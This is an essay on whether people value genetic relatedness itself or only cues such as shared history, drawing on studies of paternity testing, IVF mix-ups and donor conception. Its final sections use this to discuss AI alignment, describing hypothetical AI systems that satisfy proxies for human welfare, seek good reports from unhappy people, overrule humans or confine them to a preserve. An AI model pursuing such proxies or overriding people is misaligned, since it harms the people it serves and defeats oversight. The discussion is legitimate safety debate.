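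Attachment may count for more as a child grows. In 2025 Israel's Supreme Court awarded a girl to the couple who had raised her through several operations for a heart defect, partly because she was deeply attached to them. The decision concerned the girl's welfare, so it isn't evidence of what her genetic parents felt. Prince and colleagues also point out that people choose IVF for several reasons. Some mainly want to experience pregnancy or to have a family, and a woman who began by wanting a genetic child may feel differently after carrying someone else's.

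### Men who learn that a child isn't theirs

A man who cares about relatedness and doubts that a child is his can now find out with a DNA test. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2024), in *Uncertainty about paternity*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in Germany and 1,000 in Spain. On average, Germans guessed that 10 per cent of fathers wrongly believe a child is theirs, and Spaniards guessed 20 per cent. Yet only about 4 per cent of fathers in either country said they had taken a DNA test. Among men without children, 38 per cent in Germany and 33 per cent in Spain said they would test a child if they had one, mostly without telling their wives.

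Suppose a paternity test costs €200 and raising a child costs a father €100,000. If he would stop paying for a child who wasn't his, the test would be worth buying even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that the child wasn't his, since it would save him €1,000 on average. Most fathers evidently don't reason like this. But a test can also damage a marriage. Among women with children, 13 per cent in Germany and 25 per cent in Spain said they would refuse a husband's request or threaten to leave him, and another 30 per cent in each country said they would agree but take offence. A man may also think his wife is much more faithful than average.

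Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the low rate of testing by anticipated regret: men avoid information they might later wish they didn't have. In support, they found that men who bought optional insurance, another way of avoiding regret, were less likely to want a test. This explanation doesn't settle whether fathers care about relatedness itself. A father who thought relatedness irrelevant could fear only learning that his wife had been unfaithful, while one who cared about it might also fear losing his sense that the child was his.

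Men who get a negative paternity test result often react as if it had changed what the child is to them. Lyn Turney's *Paternity testing and the biological determination of fatherhood* found that biology mattered to the men she studied. The Age reports that she interviewed 64 people, and that most of the men who had sought a test and got a negative result felt they were no longer fathers in any sense. Many of them grieved. One man, whose former wife had ended all contact, said of the girl, "I still think of her as my daughter." The Sunday Times Magazine's *Who's Your Daddy* (2004) quotes a man who had raised a boy to the age of five. He had felt like the boy's father and was still called Daddy, "but he's not my son and it's better he knows that".

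If only cues mattered, a paternity test shouldn't end a man's sense of being a father. However, Turney also found that some men couldn't separate their feelings for the child from their anger at its mother. *False Blood, Real Bonds*, a South African article, argues that the deception causes most of the harm, because the man has organised his life around something untrue. Reputation also matters. In *Moral crime!*, Muzingili, Gozho and Robson (2025) studied 22 Zimbabwean men with negative paternity results, who described betrayal, loss of identity, stigma and isolation. Ezeaku (2026) reviewed nine studies of unexpected parentage and reports that such news undermined men's role as fathers, especially where people link fatherhood to masculinity and lineage.

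Men who seek paternity tests are also unusual, since many already suspect the mother or have left her, and some hope to stop paying child support. FindLaw's *The relationship of biology to legal fatherhood* describes other men who went to court to remain the legal fathers of children they had raised who weren't biologically theirs.

*False Blood, Real Bonds* (2026) suggests a way to separate the motives by distinguishing cases in which the mother lied from those in which no one knew the truth. If men withdraw only because of betrayal, they should stay just as attached when nobody deceived them, but if they partly value relatedness, their attachment should weaken somewhat in both cases. Ezeaku found little research that had measured fathers' reactions in a standard way or followed them over time, so this comparison has yet to be made.

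The reverse discovery, that one has a child, also moves some men. One man in Turney's study learned years later that he had a son, and was sad to have missed the boy's life. They had no shared history to explain his sadness, though he was also angry that someone had kept the truth from him.

### Parents who knew from the start

Lesbian couples who use donated sperm know in advance what biological tie each woman will have to the child. In some couples, one woman supplies the egg and the other carries the baby, so both have a biological tie. In others, one woman does both and her partner has none. *Relationships between mothers and children in families formed by shared biological motherhood* found no difference between the two kinds of family in the quality of the mothers' relationships with their children, or in how close they felt or how jealous they were of each other. This fits the proxy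 view well, but couples choose between the two arrangements, and those who would have minded a missing tie could have chosen the one that gives both women a tie.

*Mothers in same‐sex relationships* reports that women who had given birth to one of their children but not another found that the bond with the child they had not given birth to took longer to form. One mother said she first had to spend a lot of time at home with the child. Pregnancy and breastfeeding could explain the delay as easily as genes could.

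### People who look for genetic relatives

In *Donor-conceived adolescents' interest in obtaining information*, Groundstroem, Paulin and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the Swedish adolescents they studied intended to ask about their donor. Donor-conceived people usually have no history with the donor, so kinship cues can hardly explain this interest. Adolescents whose families functioned better were more often unsure about asking. Perhaps they felt less need to know, or worried about hurting their parents.

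Far fewer people have requested information about their sperm donor. *Are open-identity donors prepared for release of their identity?* reports that only 7 per cent of those eligible in Sweden had done so, compared with about a third of the young adults in two American studies. *‘I have to remind myself that everyone’s search is different’* describes a British survey of 88 donor-conceived adults, in which 44 per cent were actively searching for genetic relatives, 50 per cent were open to contact and 6 per cent weren't searching. About three-quarters of the respondents had heard of the survey through organisations for donor-conceived people, which probably attract those who want to search.

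Being curious about a donor is also different from caring about him. A girl may want to know where she got her nose, or whether heart disease runs in the family, without being willing to lend the donor money. If people partly value relatedness itself, they should be more willing to make sacrifices for a newly found father or half-brother than for an equally likeable stranger. These studies counted intentions, requests and searches rather than sacrifices, so they can't show whether people have this preference.

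Contact can create a sense of obligation. Skandrani, Moro and Harf (2021), in *The Search for Origin of Young Adoptees*, studied five adoptive families in which birth relatives had contacted the adopted adolescent. Parents and adolescents described anxiety and intrusion, but also guilt and debt. Feeling indebted to birth relatives is closer to a reason for helping them, but it may reflect gratitude for life or pity for their circumstances rather than concern for relatedness itself. All five families had sought counselling, so they were probably more troubled than most.

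Learning that a father isn't one's genetic father can be distressing too. *DNA tests revealing non-biological fathers can trigger mental health challenges* (Staloch, 2023) reports that adults who discovered this through home DNA tests had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and panic. The severity of their symptoms depended partly on how their family reacted and whether their relationship with their mother had suffered. Like the men who took paternity tests, they discovered a secret as well as the lack of a genetic tie, so the missing tie may not explain all of their distress.

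### Children without DNA

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to try to separate love of children from concern for genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for longer, with the same personality and no harmful side effects. A few parents might refuse at first, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the treatment to become universal eventually. They take this as a sign that people don't care about propagating their DNA. Soares had already asked in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022) whether parents would feel that nearly everything of value was lost if their children moved to silicon.

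*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that this confuses two meanings of "gene". A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. If selection favoured the molecule as such, animals should fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, which would take few resources. They don't, because spare copies add nothing to fitness unless they lead to more offspring with the same traits. On this view, parents who want to pass on their traits already want what selection favours. A commenter called TurnTrout had made a similar point to Soares, that our evolutionary history fits the goal of spreading one's genome and the goal of spreading the information in it equally well.

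Whether the reply works depends on what the treated children pass on, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. The reply works if the new machinery stores the same inherited information and copies it to the next generation. The grandchildren will then take after their grandparents as much as ever, so parents who accept the treatment give up nothing that selection acts on.

Now suppose that every treated person's children receive standard machinery from a factory and inherit nothing from either family. The grandparents' line of descent then ends as surely as if their child were infertile, whichever meaning of "gene" we use. If parents accepted this version just as readily, that would be much stronger evidence that they don't care about descent.

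It still wouldn't be proof, because parents who value their child's extra health at *g* and continued descent at *d* will accept the treatment whenever *g* is greater than *d*. Their acceptance would show only that they value descent less than a long life free of illness, and *d* could still be large. A better test would be to remove the medical benefit and ask parents what they would pay to avoid the factory version. Parents who didn't care about descent would pay nothing, unless the child objected or they valued family resemblance for other reasons. Couples today make a similar choice when they choose IVF with their own eggs and sperm over a donated embryo. Either could give them a pregnancy and a newborn, so their preference suggests that their *d* is above zero, although custom may have taught them to want a genetic child.

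The reply also goes too far in equating passing on traits with propagating genes. A man who teaches his adopted son his trade, religion and sense of humour passes on traits without passing on genes in either sense. A stranger with the same eyes and temper is not his relative, because Hamilton's *r* counts only copies inherited from a recent common ancestor. The post concedes that transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome, blur its distinction between a unit of heredity and a molecule.

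### What an AI that loved people like a parent would do

Some people see family love as a reason for optimism about AI. Natural selection shapes motives only crudely, by favouring those who leave more offspring, yet it produced strong and discriminating care for relatives. Developers can adjust an AI system's network directly, so perhaps they could instil care for people that is at least as strong and discriminating.

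Soares answers that a value merely correlated with its target will drift away from it under strong optimisation. A powerful optimiser often reaches extreme outcomes, where similar goals differ most. For example, an AI that values conversations with happy people might find helping people the easiest way to have more of them while its abilities are modest. With greater abilities, it might find it easier to manufacture convincing imitations. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to genetic fitness, and call the result "only a pointless shadow" of what humans would want.

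TurnTrout objected that this argument may prove too much. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee at about $40 a month, and doubted that this difference would put them in serious conflict if one became very powerful.

The effect of a small difference in values depends on how the values combine. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a tenth of the weight in its decisions and another goal the rest. If the value of each goal rises with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, the AI will devote a tenth of its resources to human welfare, however many it has. If returns don't diminish and a unit of resources achieves equally much for either goal, it will devote everything to the other goal. If it values only a proxy for human welfare, it will devote nothing to welfare itself once it finds a way to satisfy the proxy with fewer resources.

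Whether people value relatedness itself therefore matters to the analogy. If they partly do, selection may have instilled a concern for something close to what it selects for, and that concern could survive new technology. If they value only proxies, selection instilled no such concern. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a slight concern for humans would help much in any case. They think an AI with such a concern might at best keep a few people on a small preserve, and they expect something far worse.

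Kaj Sotala questions whether selection has fitness as its target. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. When soot blackened English cities, selection favoured dark peppered moths, and when the air cleared it favoured light ones. Biologists could calculate which moths were fitter in both periods, but selection acted on their colour. By the same reasoning, selection favoured people who cared for their offspring, and people still do. AI developers can also reward the same behaviour throughout training, whereas the traits that selection favours change with the environment. Sotala takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about people would keep caring as it became more capable.

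"Caring for offspring" is only one description of what selection favoured. Since the newborn an ancestral woman nursed was nearly always her own, selection would have favoured love of one's genetic children and love of whatever baby one nursed almost equally. AI training can leave the same ambiguity. An AI that wants people to be well and one that wants them to report being well may earn the same reward until someone finds a way to get good reports from unhappy people.

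An AI that cared for people as good parents care for children might still have parents' faults. Parents favour their own children, so the AI might devote itself to the people it knew and neglect everyone else. Parents also overrule their children, sometimes against the children's interests, as when they arrange a marriage that mainly benefits the family. Most children eventually become independent, but people might never become independent of an AI far more capable than they were.

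False cues might also satisfy a motive to care. Baby-faced dogs receive care that evolved for infants, and an AI that responded to human faces and voices might direct its care to artificial characters that displayed them more vividly than people do. Some false cues lose their effect once they are discovered. A mother who finds that the crying she heard came from a doll will stop trying to comfort it, because the crying mattered to her only as a sign of a child in need. But if she learns that the hospital gave her someone else's son, she will probably go on loving him, because she loves the boy himself. Her love is a mistake by the standard of inclusive fitness, though it is good for the boy.

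If an AI became attached to particular people in this way, those people might be fairly safe even if its feelings weren't the ones its training was meant to produce. If it cared only about signs of human welfare, it might be content with substitutes. And an AI devoted to the people already alive might not want there to be more people, just as parents who adore their two children may not want a third.
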